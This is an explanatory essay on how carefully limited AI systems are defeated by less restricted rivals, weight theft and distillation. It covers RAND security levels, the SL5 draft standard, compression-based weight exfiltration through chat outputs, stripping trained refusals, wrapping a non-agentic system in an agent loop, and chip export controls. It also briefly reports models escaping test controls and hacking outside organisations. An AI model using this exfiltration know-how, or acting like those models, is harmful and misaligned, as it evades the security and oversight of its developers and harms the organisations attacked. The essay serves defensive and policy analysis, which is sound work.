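# AI theft and less restricted developers: how a carefully limited AI system can be defeated from outside

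## What a restricted AI system is and how others can defeat it

A restricted AI system is one whose developer deliberately limits what it can do, what it will answer or who may use it, for safety. Safeguards are the measures that enforce those limits. They apply only to that developer's system, so an outsider who wants the same abilities without the limits can build a similar system, steal the original, or copy it from its outputs or its design. These three routes matter most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because outsiders have the most to gain from those models.

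An imaginary laboratory has trained a model with expert-level skill in chemistry and in finding software flaws. It keeps the model on its own computers and sells access over the internet. One filter checks each question for signs of weapons work, another checks each answer, and customers who want help with sensitive research must first prove who they are. For a year, nobody gets anything dangerous out of the service.

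Three outsiders then get around the restrictions without having to trick a filter. A rival company buys its own chips, hires its own researchers, trains a model of about the same ability and sells it without filters. A foreign intelligence service breaks into the laboratory's network and copies the model. A third company pays for ordinary access, collects many answers to harmless questions and trains its own model on them, a technique called distillation. It also hires two of the laboratory's staff, who bring algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to design and train such a model.

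The rival is a less restricted developer, meaning one that builds comparable AI without some or all of the limits a more careful developer applies. On its own, the laboratory can do nothing about the rival, which has taken nothing from it and may have broken no law. The laboratory can use ordinary security against the spies to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the systems meant to hold it. The copier is an awkward case because the laboratory sells it what it copies.

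### Weights, training and running

The spies took a very long list of numbers called the model weights, which encode what the model can do. During training, a program feeds text to the model, compares the model's predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To run the trained model, a computer combines a user's question with the fixed weights and produces an answer one token at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can do this.

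Running a model takes far less computation than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and running takes roughly two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about thirty billion times the 2 × 10¹⁴ operations needed for a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens.

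Those round numbers somewhat overstate the thief's advantage. A model that works through a hard problem at length may use 100,000 tokens on it, which brings the ratio down to 300 million. A popular service can also spend as much on running its model for millions of customers as it spent on training, but a thief doesn't need to serve that many people. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive and in the memory of a single server with several specialised chips. Larger models need more machines, but still very few compared with the number used to train them. Theft is attractive because the thief avoids the large cost of training and pays only the small cost of running the model.

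Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change them without stealing them. Everything that follows about a thief's freedom to alter a stolen model also applies to anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models.

### Where the restrictions sit

How much of a restriction survives theft depends on where the developer put it.

Many safeguards, such as filters, identity checks, limits on each customer's use and activity logs, are programs and procedures that the developer runs separately from the model. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without them. The developer can fix a faulty filter or close a suspicious account on its own service within hours, but it cannot see what anyone asks of a stolen copy or recall that copy.

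Other restrictions are in the weights themselves. Late in training, a developer can reward the model for declining certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps these trained refusals. But the developer added them with a small amount of extra training on top of an expensive base model, and anyone who holds the weights can soon remove them with a little more. Leaving knowledge out is a sturdier restriction. If the developer removed the technical literature on dangerous pathogens from the training text, a thief would have to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes data and expertise the thief may lack. Even so, a capable model can use documents that a user supplies with a question, so leaving knowledge out makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

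Finally, a developer can build the restriction into the design, so that the system lacks some ability altogether, such as the ability to act without going through a person. A stolen copy lacks that ability too, but how much this helps depends on how hard it is for someone else to add the missing part. This is the main question for both designs below.

Engineers have also proposed protecting weights in hardware, so that a thief never gets a usable copy. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from theft or sabotage first in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. The ranking reflects opinion, and the paper discloses that several of the people who ran the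 exercise work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the experts put a political measure above all the technical ones, which suggests that few of them expect engineering alone to hold off a state.

### Two designs that restrict by construction

The oracle is the older of the two. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They worry about a superintelligent system with flawed goals, and confining it to answering questions looks like a way to benefit from its intelligence while limiting what it can do. They find that even an oracle presents considerable challenges, and they review and criticise various methods of controlling it.

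Those methods help an owner who wants to keep the oracle in its box, but an owner who wants something else is a separate problem. Nick Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises the problems he listed. An oracle's answers might manipulate the people who read them. The system can also make its questions easier to answer by changing the world they are about. And an oracle that stays in its box can still serve a bad purpose, because the person asking chooses the questions.

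Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system similar to the oracle but more elaborate, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that fit the data better and can be stated more briefly. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Scientist AI is so far a research plan. At the time of the paper, researchers had tried the inference methods only on narrow problems, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

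The safety argument for Scientist AI rests on three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). According to this argument, a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only report a probability. By the same argument, a hidden agent should not emerge during training, because each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability. A theory carrying ten bits of agent-like instructions therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without them.

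That reasoning covers accidents, but not a person who adds agency from outside. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might do this, "maybe for military or economic purposes". Such a person would ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and feed the results into the next question. The surrounding program then supplies the goals and actions, and the Scientist AI supplies the intelligence. Their technical reply is a guardrail, in which a second copy of the system estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm and blocks it above a set threshold. But this kind of guardrail is part of the service built around the system, so a thief with the weights, or a rival who built the same design from the published description, can run the system without it.

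They write that none of these risks "can be mitigated by technical solutions alone", and they also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that some risk will remain even with laws and treaties. If a hostile actor turned a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent, defending against it might take a superintelligent agent that people could trust. They give this as one reason to build such an agent, which is a striking concession in a paper whose main proposal is to avoid agents. Even a developer that keeps its own restriction perfectly may still need a defense against someone who did not.

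### Why outsiders would want the agent

All this matters more if an unrestricted version has a great deal to offer, as Gwern's essay argues it does. The essay criticizes the idea of a "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, modeled on Google Maps. In Karnofsky's description, a tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose, then displays the result for a person to use or ignore. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. Karnofsky was reassured that programmers can separate the two steps and set the second to "display", but anyone else who holds the software can set it to "execute" for the same reason.

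Gwern expects them to do so, first for economic reasons. A person who approves each step becomes the bottleneck as the machine speeds up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, faster software can at most double the system's speed. Human checking may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players handed most of the play to the program and chose among the moves it suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

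The essay's less familiar argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that passively takes what it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always behave as a tool by only answering. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

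A shorter piece, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool AI may itself recommend being used as an agent. If its owner asks for the most efficient plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well include using it as an agent. The owner then only has to follow the recommendation.

There is a good reply to the claim about intelligence. Much of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict an enormous fixed body of text, without taking any action, and one can view an agent as a fairly thin layer on top of that. On this view, tools and agents are specialised products, and a developer who sells only tools need not fall behind in what its systems know or can work out. Bengio and colleagues make a compatible point about science, where the prediction of protein structures advanced enormously without agents. But if the intelligence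 is in the static model, an outsider who gets hold of that model can easily add the agent layer, so a restricted design that keeps up with agents is also easy to convert into one.

The economic half of the argument has held up better. Bengio and his co-authors observe that the leading companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents, and that commercial and military competition favors more autonomous systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation more bluntly, saying that agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in particular fields. Even then, all developers would still face competitive pressure to build them.

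### One developer out of many

Suppose that n developers can each build a dangerous system, and that each has the same probability p of ignoring the limits. One developer keeps to them with probability 1 − p. If the decisions are independent, all n keep to them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 10%, the combined probability is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a real-world figure for n. It counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which are documents describing how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such risk management is voluntary. For twelve developers at 10% each, the combined probability is 72%, and lowering it to 10% would require a probability below 0.9% for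 each developer. The count omits developers with no framework, who would be the most worrying.

The same calculation applies to theft. If five careful developers hold comparable weights and each has a 10% chance of losing a copy, there is a 41% chance that at least one copy is stolen, even if all five observe every limit. If each developer also has a 10% chance of defecting, there are ten possible failures and a 65% chance that at least one happens.

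The weak point is the assumption that developers act independently, since they read the same research, answer to some of the same governments and watch each other. Suppose that in half of possible futures the climate is strict and nobody ignores the limits, while in the other half it is lax and each developer independently has a 20% chance of ignoring them. Each developer's average probability is still 10%, but the chance of at least one defector falls to 34% for five developers and 45% for ten. If all developers always made the same choice, it would be 10% regardless of their number. Dependence can also raise the chance of a defector, because when most developers hold back, another may be tempted to defect to win the customers they turn away. In the extreme case where exactly one of ten always defects, each can still have a 10% probability of defecting, but the chance of at least one defector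 is 100%.

So p and n alone only place the probability of a breach among ten developers somewhere between 10% and 100%, and the 65% figure assumes that no developer influences another. The value of p can also change, because one defection may persuade others that they can't keep their own limits, and no formula with a fixed p captures that. Still, unless the developers all keep or break their limits together, adding more of them without making each more reliable tends to make a breach more likely.

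A defector does not have to be reckless either. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share the same good aims, any of them can take some action alone, and each must estimate, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for all, and the group takes harmful actions more often than a typical member would.

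Suppose that releasing a system without limits is harmful on balance, and that each developer's estimate of its value is off by a random, normally distributed error. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, a given developer will wrongly judge the release beneficial about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58% among five developers and 82% among ten. The earlier formula still applies, but p now comes from honest misjudgement rather than indifference. Well-meaning developers can escape the curse by pooling their estimates, or by agreeing that nobody acts until most of them concur. These remedies do nothing about a developer who does not care what the others think, and little about errors they all share.

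### Where people disagree

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would secure model weights and research secrets so that thieves and copiers get as little as possible. Others want careful developers to stay ahead and use their lead, called their safety margin, to make powerful systems safe before less careful developers catch up. Advocates of common rules would hold every developer to the same limits. This would remove the safety tax, which is the speed, ability or revenue a developer loses by applying limits its rivals do not. Some would deter rival states from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage their projects. Those who think the spread of the technology is unavoidable or good would accept open release and focus on strengthening public defences.

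Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. Can anyone stop a determined government from stealing model weights? How much of a model's ability can a rival copy without taking the weights? How far behind are the less restricted developers, and which limits do they leave out? And does competition lead careful developers to loosen their own limits, even when no one steals or copies their models?

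## The case for locking up weights and research secrets

The spies copied the imaginary laboratory's weights but not its filters or identity checks. People who put security first conclude that until a developer can prevent such theft, its other safety measures protect the public only from people who don't steal the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

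Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tied the argument to international rivalry in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected careful developers to need a lead over China to have time for safety work, and he pointed out that a lead helps little if spies can copy the result. On this view, security comes before the other strategies because they depend on it. For example, a developer gains nothing by spending six months testing a model that somebody else already has.

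Security work also has to start before a developer's models are dangerous, because secure buildings and new chips take years to design and build. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that many people expect AI to approach human-level generality within one to three years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort to reach the highest of RAND's security levels.

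### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

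- running unauthorised code
- stealing or misusing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around the security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

Companies need to cover the whole list because one gap can be enough to lose the weights. A company with excellent software security can still lose them to a bribed engineer, and spending more on software won't prevent that. It can also lose them through one forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

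RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login; access limited to what each job requires; basic staff training |
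| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits enforced in hardware; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers |
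| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The rising number of layers reflects an assumption that some will fail. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If the same administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker who obtains it can get through every layer.

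Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against states as well. The experts rated eight of the 38 attack vectors as likely infeasible for everyone up to crime syndicates but feasible for leading states. A company that has only faced criminals may never have considered these eight. RAND suspects its feasibility scores are too low, because national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

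These levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them as a whole. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. A later section considers whether it has since become achievable.

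### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into something a company could build. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard and covers only measures that need years of preparation. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of a thousand experts, up to a billion dollars and several years, and the typical defender is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

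The design has two rings. The outer ring is a private network with no connection to the internet, where staff and AI systems can write code and run experiments fairly freely. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the models and the machines that run or train them. Code runs in an enclave only if somebody has tested it and signed it cryptographically, and nobody can try out code there interactively. Each enclave must fit in one building. To move more data out than the hardware limit allows, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive.

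The buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms that handle secret intelligence. They have interlocking entrance doors, no wireless devices, and shielding against electronic emissions. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff are divided into five sensitivity levels, and higher levels require deeper background checks. Only staff at the top level may enter unescorted.

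The chips are a harder problem. The standard requires AI chips in an enclave to protect the weights even from the host computer, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering, but Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on the host computer's processor instead of the AI chip itself. The researchers urge developers to press chip makers for these protections now, while the designs can still be changed.

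The draft leaves several questions unsettled. It gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data. It expresses doubt that private background checks can catch a state's recruits, and it says it is unclear whether encrypted long-distance links would withstand a state attacker. If they would not, training one model across several sites might become impossible. The draft also requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, but acknowledges that there is no reliable way to do this.

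A less obvious limit is that the standard covers only models that a developer uses internally, because it allows no publicly accessible component on the SL5 network. RAND had already noted that serving the public at SL5 would take further research. A company therefore cannot yet sell public access to its best model while protecting it at SL5.

### What each defence stops

**Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access** is the cheapest defence, and it makes most of the others possible, since nobody can guard copies they have lost track of. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing the weights, for money or under threat. With a thousand such people, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 63%. With thirty, it is 3%. Some of RAND's experts wanted access limited to that few people and thought weights could not be secure otherwise.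 Others called such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make the cuts easier, because most researchers need to run or examine a model but very few need a file containing it.

**Two-person approval.** If every sensitive action requires two people, neither a bribed employee nor a hacker with one employee's stolen login can carry it out alone. Two colluding employees still can, and so can an attacker who takes over the software that checks for approval. Against the second threat, the SL5 draft suggests splitting the cryptographic keys so that neither person holds a whole one.

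**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before receiving the key, the processor proves cryptographically which program it is running. These protections keep the weights from a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who controls the operating system. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024.

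Two years later, Gekker and colleagues report that the big cloud companies and chip makers offer it, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems. Most of the effort has gone into running models, although training involves equally sensitive material. An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. Commercial products generally do not claim to withstand an attacker who can examine the chip in a laboratory.

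**Sealed hardware for weights.** RAND recommends developing a device modelled on the hardware security modules that banks use for cryptographic keys. These modules calculate with a key but have no function for releasing it. A weight module would accept questions and return answers without releasing the weights. If engineers can build one big enough for a model that fills many chips, it would stop both insiders and hackers from stealing the weights, but a rival could still train a model on the answers.

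Isolating a network from the outside world stops anyone who can attack only over the internet, which is most attackers. States have other ways in. RAND lists access to isolated networks among its 38 attack vectors, and the Stuxnet software damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges through computers that were not connected to the internet. An isolated network therefore also needs controls on everything that people carry in and out.

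**Limits on outgoing data.** Weights are much larger than most answers, so a developer can slow theft but still let answers through by restricting how fast any data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Ideally the connection is physically unable to go faster, so the limit holds even if all the software has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder.

In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It described more than a hundred controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments. They included two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that staff computers could run only approved programs, and early limits on outgoing bandwidth.

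### How long a theft takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy it out. Compressing it tenfold first would cut that to about 1.2 days. A security team that would probably notice something within a week has a good chance of stopping the uncompressed transfer but a poor chance of stopping the compressed one.

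A lower limit on outgoing data slows theft further, but it also restricts legitimate work. To make stealing the uncompressed weights take a year, the developer would have to hold outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes a second. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so everyone using the model would share about 8,000 tokens a second. If the developer has to assume tenfold compression, they would share only 800. That might be enough for a small research team, but it would cripple a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers unless most of their output stayed inside the enclave. The SL5 draft suggests keeping output inside, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful with few drawbacks, and others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for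 legitimate use. Given how much laboratories' needs differ, each group could be right about some of them.

How hard a model is to steal depends a good deal on how far a thief can compress it. Engineers normally compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes and claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs".

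Their best-supported result comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a factor of about 14, and repaired it using about 0.01% as much text as its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, it fell to 48.4%. The example above compresses one byte per parameter tenfold, to 0.8 bits, which lies between these two results.

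A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At 1.52 bits, its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, which removes about half of its advantage over guessing. Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, and this result doesn't show otherwise, because they gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training. Their highest figure, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion parameters, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the original ones, not on full tests of what the model could still do. A careful defender should plan for compression of ten times or more, but the evidence for a hundred times is weak.

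Brown and colleagues also estimate how compression would affect a theft through a public chat service. They assume the intruder has reached the unencrypted weights but cannot physically remove a drive, and must hide the data in ordinary answers to fake accounts. The model is about the size outsiders have attributed to GPT-4. The intruder controls 200,000 accounts, can hide weights in a tenth of the data sent to them, and faces a 0.1% chance of detection each day.

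With these figures, a text-only service would take about 6,000 days to leak the whole model, or about 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the leak would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. In the text-only case, compression raises the thief's probability of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. In the image case, the probability is already 89% without compression because the assumed detection rate is so low. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, compression would raise the probability in the image case from 0.2% to 83%.

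Some of these assumptions favor the thief. A factor of 32 is more than any fully tested result in the study supports, and the calculation ignores the computing work the thief would have to do on the victim's machines and the attention it might attract. Another assumption favors the defender, who is given perfect knowledge of what normal traffic looks like. With any reasonable choice of numbers, a system that sends out images, speech or video offers a thief a much wider channel than one that sends text, so a developer should keep the weights away from the machines that produce those media.

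The study tests three defences in the model itself. One, extra training to make the weights harder to compress, raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. Another repeatedly scrambles the weights so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. It looked better until the researchers, acting as attackers, undid the scrambling for a single layer. Recovering an entire model that way was much harder.

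They prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It takes few resources and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the thief in their own study used a billion tokens to repair a compressed model. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Even a perfect watermark identifies a stolen copy only after the theft.

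### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

All of these calculations depend on the size of the weights, which doesn't protect research secrets. The idea behind a better training method may fit in a paragraph, which someone could send over a one-megabyte-a-second connection in about a thousandth of a second, or repeat in conversation. Aschenbrenner thought that algorithmic secrets were, for the time being, even more important to protect than weights, because laboratories were already developing the methods for the most powerful systems.

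*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to research secrets. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years behind needs eight times as much computing power to match the leader, and a few well-chosen documents could close most of that gap. The later discussion of copying covers how often this happens.

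They identify 44 attack vectors, and the striking ones have little to do with hacking. The people they consulted rated approaches through staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Loyal employees can also leak secrets when they give conference talks, chat with friends at other companies or leave diagrams on screens. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

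Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people and few machines hold all of it. They describe five insight security levels that match RAND's five classes of attacker. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formally classified documents, separate network segments and a programme for detecting insider threats, all of which a normal company could manage. At levels 4 and 5, a laboratory would have to work in shielded, separate facilities, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and conversations.

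Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the levels as a way to work out what it would take to protect a particular secret from a particular attacker, without saying that any developer should go that far. They advise anyone who may need the top levels to start planning the slow parts now. A developer could reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, although stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

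### Objections and replies

**Security slows research**, and nobody in this debate denies it. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive vetting can drive away talented staff. Safety research suffers as well. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so the SL5 draft would require their programs to be tested and signed, then run inside the enclave.

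The reply is that theft would set a developer back further than security does. Suppose a developer has a twelve-month lead, and strict security slows it by a fifth while its rival keeps its pace. Over a year, it loses 2.4 months of that lead. If a theft would erase the entire lead, security is worth the delay once it lowers the year's chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible against criminals and insiders but may not be against a state that would get in anyway, so the strength of the reply depends on whether the highest security levels work. The Task Force proposes preparing early and switching on the strictest measures only when a model warrants them, which postpones much of the slowdown but requires the developer to recognise such a model in time.

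**Secrecy hinders outside scrutiny.** Regulators, academics and journalists can't check work that is hidden from them, and compartmentalisation keeps even employees from knowing enough to raise an alarm. Defenders of security answer that outsiders can inspect a model without having a copy of it. An evaluator can question it through a restricted interface or work inside the secure facility. Confidential computing may also help, since it can prove to an outsider which program a machine is running.

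This answer is technically sound, but it assumes that the developer lets the inspectors in. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification is meaningful. Without a guaranteed right of access for outsiders, a security regime would hide a developer's mistakes as well as protect its weights.

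**Security concentrates power.** Shielded buildings and custom chips favour the richest companies. Government vetting and classified contracts, which the SL5 draft says may prove necessary, would give the state power over those companies. When weights are locked, a few people decide who may use the most capable systems.

One reply is that theft doesn't distribute power fairly either, since the model goes to whoever has the best spies. Another is that a developer can sell access widely without giving anyone the weights, and that RAND's proposals don't cover models that are safe to publish. Neither reply addresses abuse by the developer or its own government. RAND observes that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services operate against targets at home. A country needs courts and legislatures to restrain officials who have legal authority, because the measures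 that keep foreign spies out do little to stop them.

**Security does not stop independent rivals.** A rival that trains its own model has no need to steal. Security alone cannot answer this objection, and most of its advocates accept that. They claim that security is necessary but not sufficient. A rival that cannot steal must pay for its own training run and find its own methods, and for as long as that takes, the careful developer's limits still govern the most capable system. How long that is depends on how fast each of them works, so security that slows the careful developer's research also shortens the lead it was meant to protect.

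## The case for staying ahead of less careful developers

A developer that cannot stop rivals from training their own models can still try to stay ahead of them. If the most careful developer is also the most advanced, it has time to test a dangerous system before anyone else has one, and it may be able to set the rules for how others later use theirs. Most people who make this case apply it to countries, with the United States and its allies as the careful leader and China as the rival.

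### The argument and its premises

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a well-known version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He published it in January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he thought it might direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, pull ahead in everything. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become lasting. He added that he wanted to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's medical and scientific benefits.

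That argument is about power, and the essay leaves open what the leader should do about safety. Others, like Aschenbrenner, want the lead to be used for safety work. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, says each month that adversaries fail to steal American progress is another month to build safeguards.

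For a lead to make anyone safer, three things have to be true:

- the developer in front is more careful than the ones behind it
- its lead lasts long enough to be useful
- it spends the lead on safety instead of on getting further ahead

The leading developers have not always looked careful. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article in favour of protecting the American lead, opens with OpenAI models that got past the controls on a test in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside organisations. Despite these lapses, the leaders could still be more careful than their rivals, as the case for staying ahead assumes. A later section examines whether they are.

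The lead is also short. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated it at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about the risks of AI. The SL5 Task Force allows a well-prepared developer six months just to switch on its strictest security.

Sacks concluded that "every month counts", which is a reason not to slow down. This is where the argument is weakest, because if the rival moves as fast as the leader, every month the leader stops for safety work permanently shortens its lead by a month. But if the rival moves only three-quarters as fast, the leader can spend three months a year on safety and stay equally far ahead. So people who want a lead for the sake of safety have good reason to slow the rival down, and the main way to do that is to deny it chips.

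### How denying chips works

Amodei starts from scaling laws, which describe how models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods make each step cheaper, by a factor of about four a year, he guesses, but companies spend the savings on a more capable model. A rival with equally good engineers but far fewer chips should therefore stay behind.

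The controls also cover the machines and memory needed to make AI chips. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, from selling them to China. Since December 2024, American rules have barred sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

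The same article estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much to use. Chinese companies narrow the gap by using American chips, which the article expects to supply two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027. These figures roughly agree, since losing two-thirds of China's computing power would widen a 16-fold gap to 48-fold.

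If methods improve fourfold each year, the rate Amodei gives, a rival that added no chips would need two years to make up a sixteenfold shortage of computing power. Rivals do add chips, and researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that the shortage alone puts them about 13 months behind. Chinese models are only about half that far behind, partly because their developers copy others' work.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the difference in production to the controls. But it also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market.

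### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

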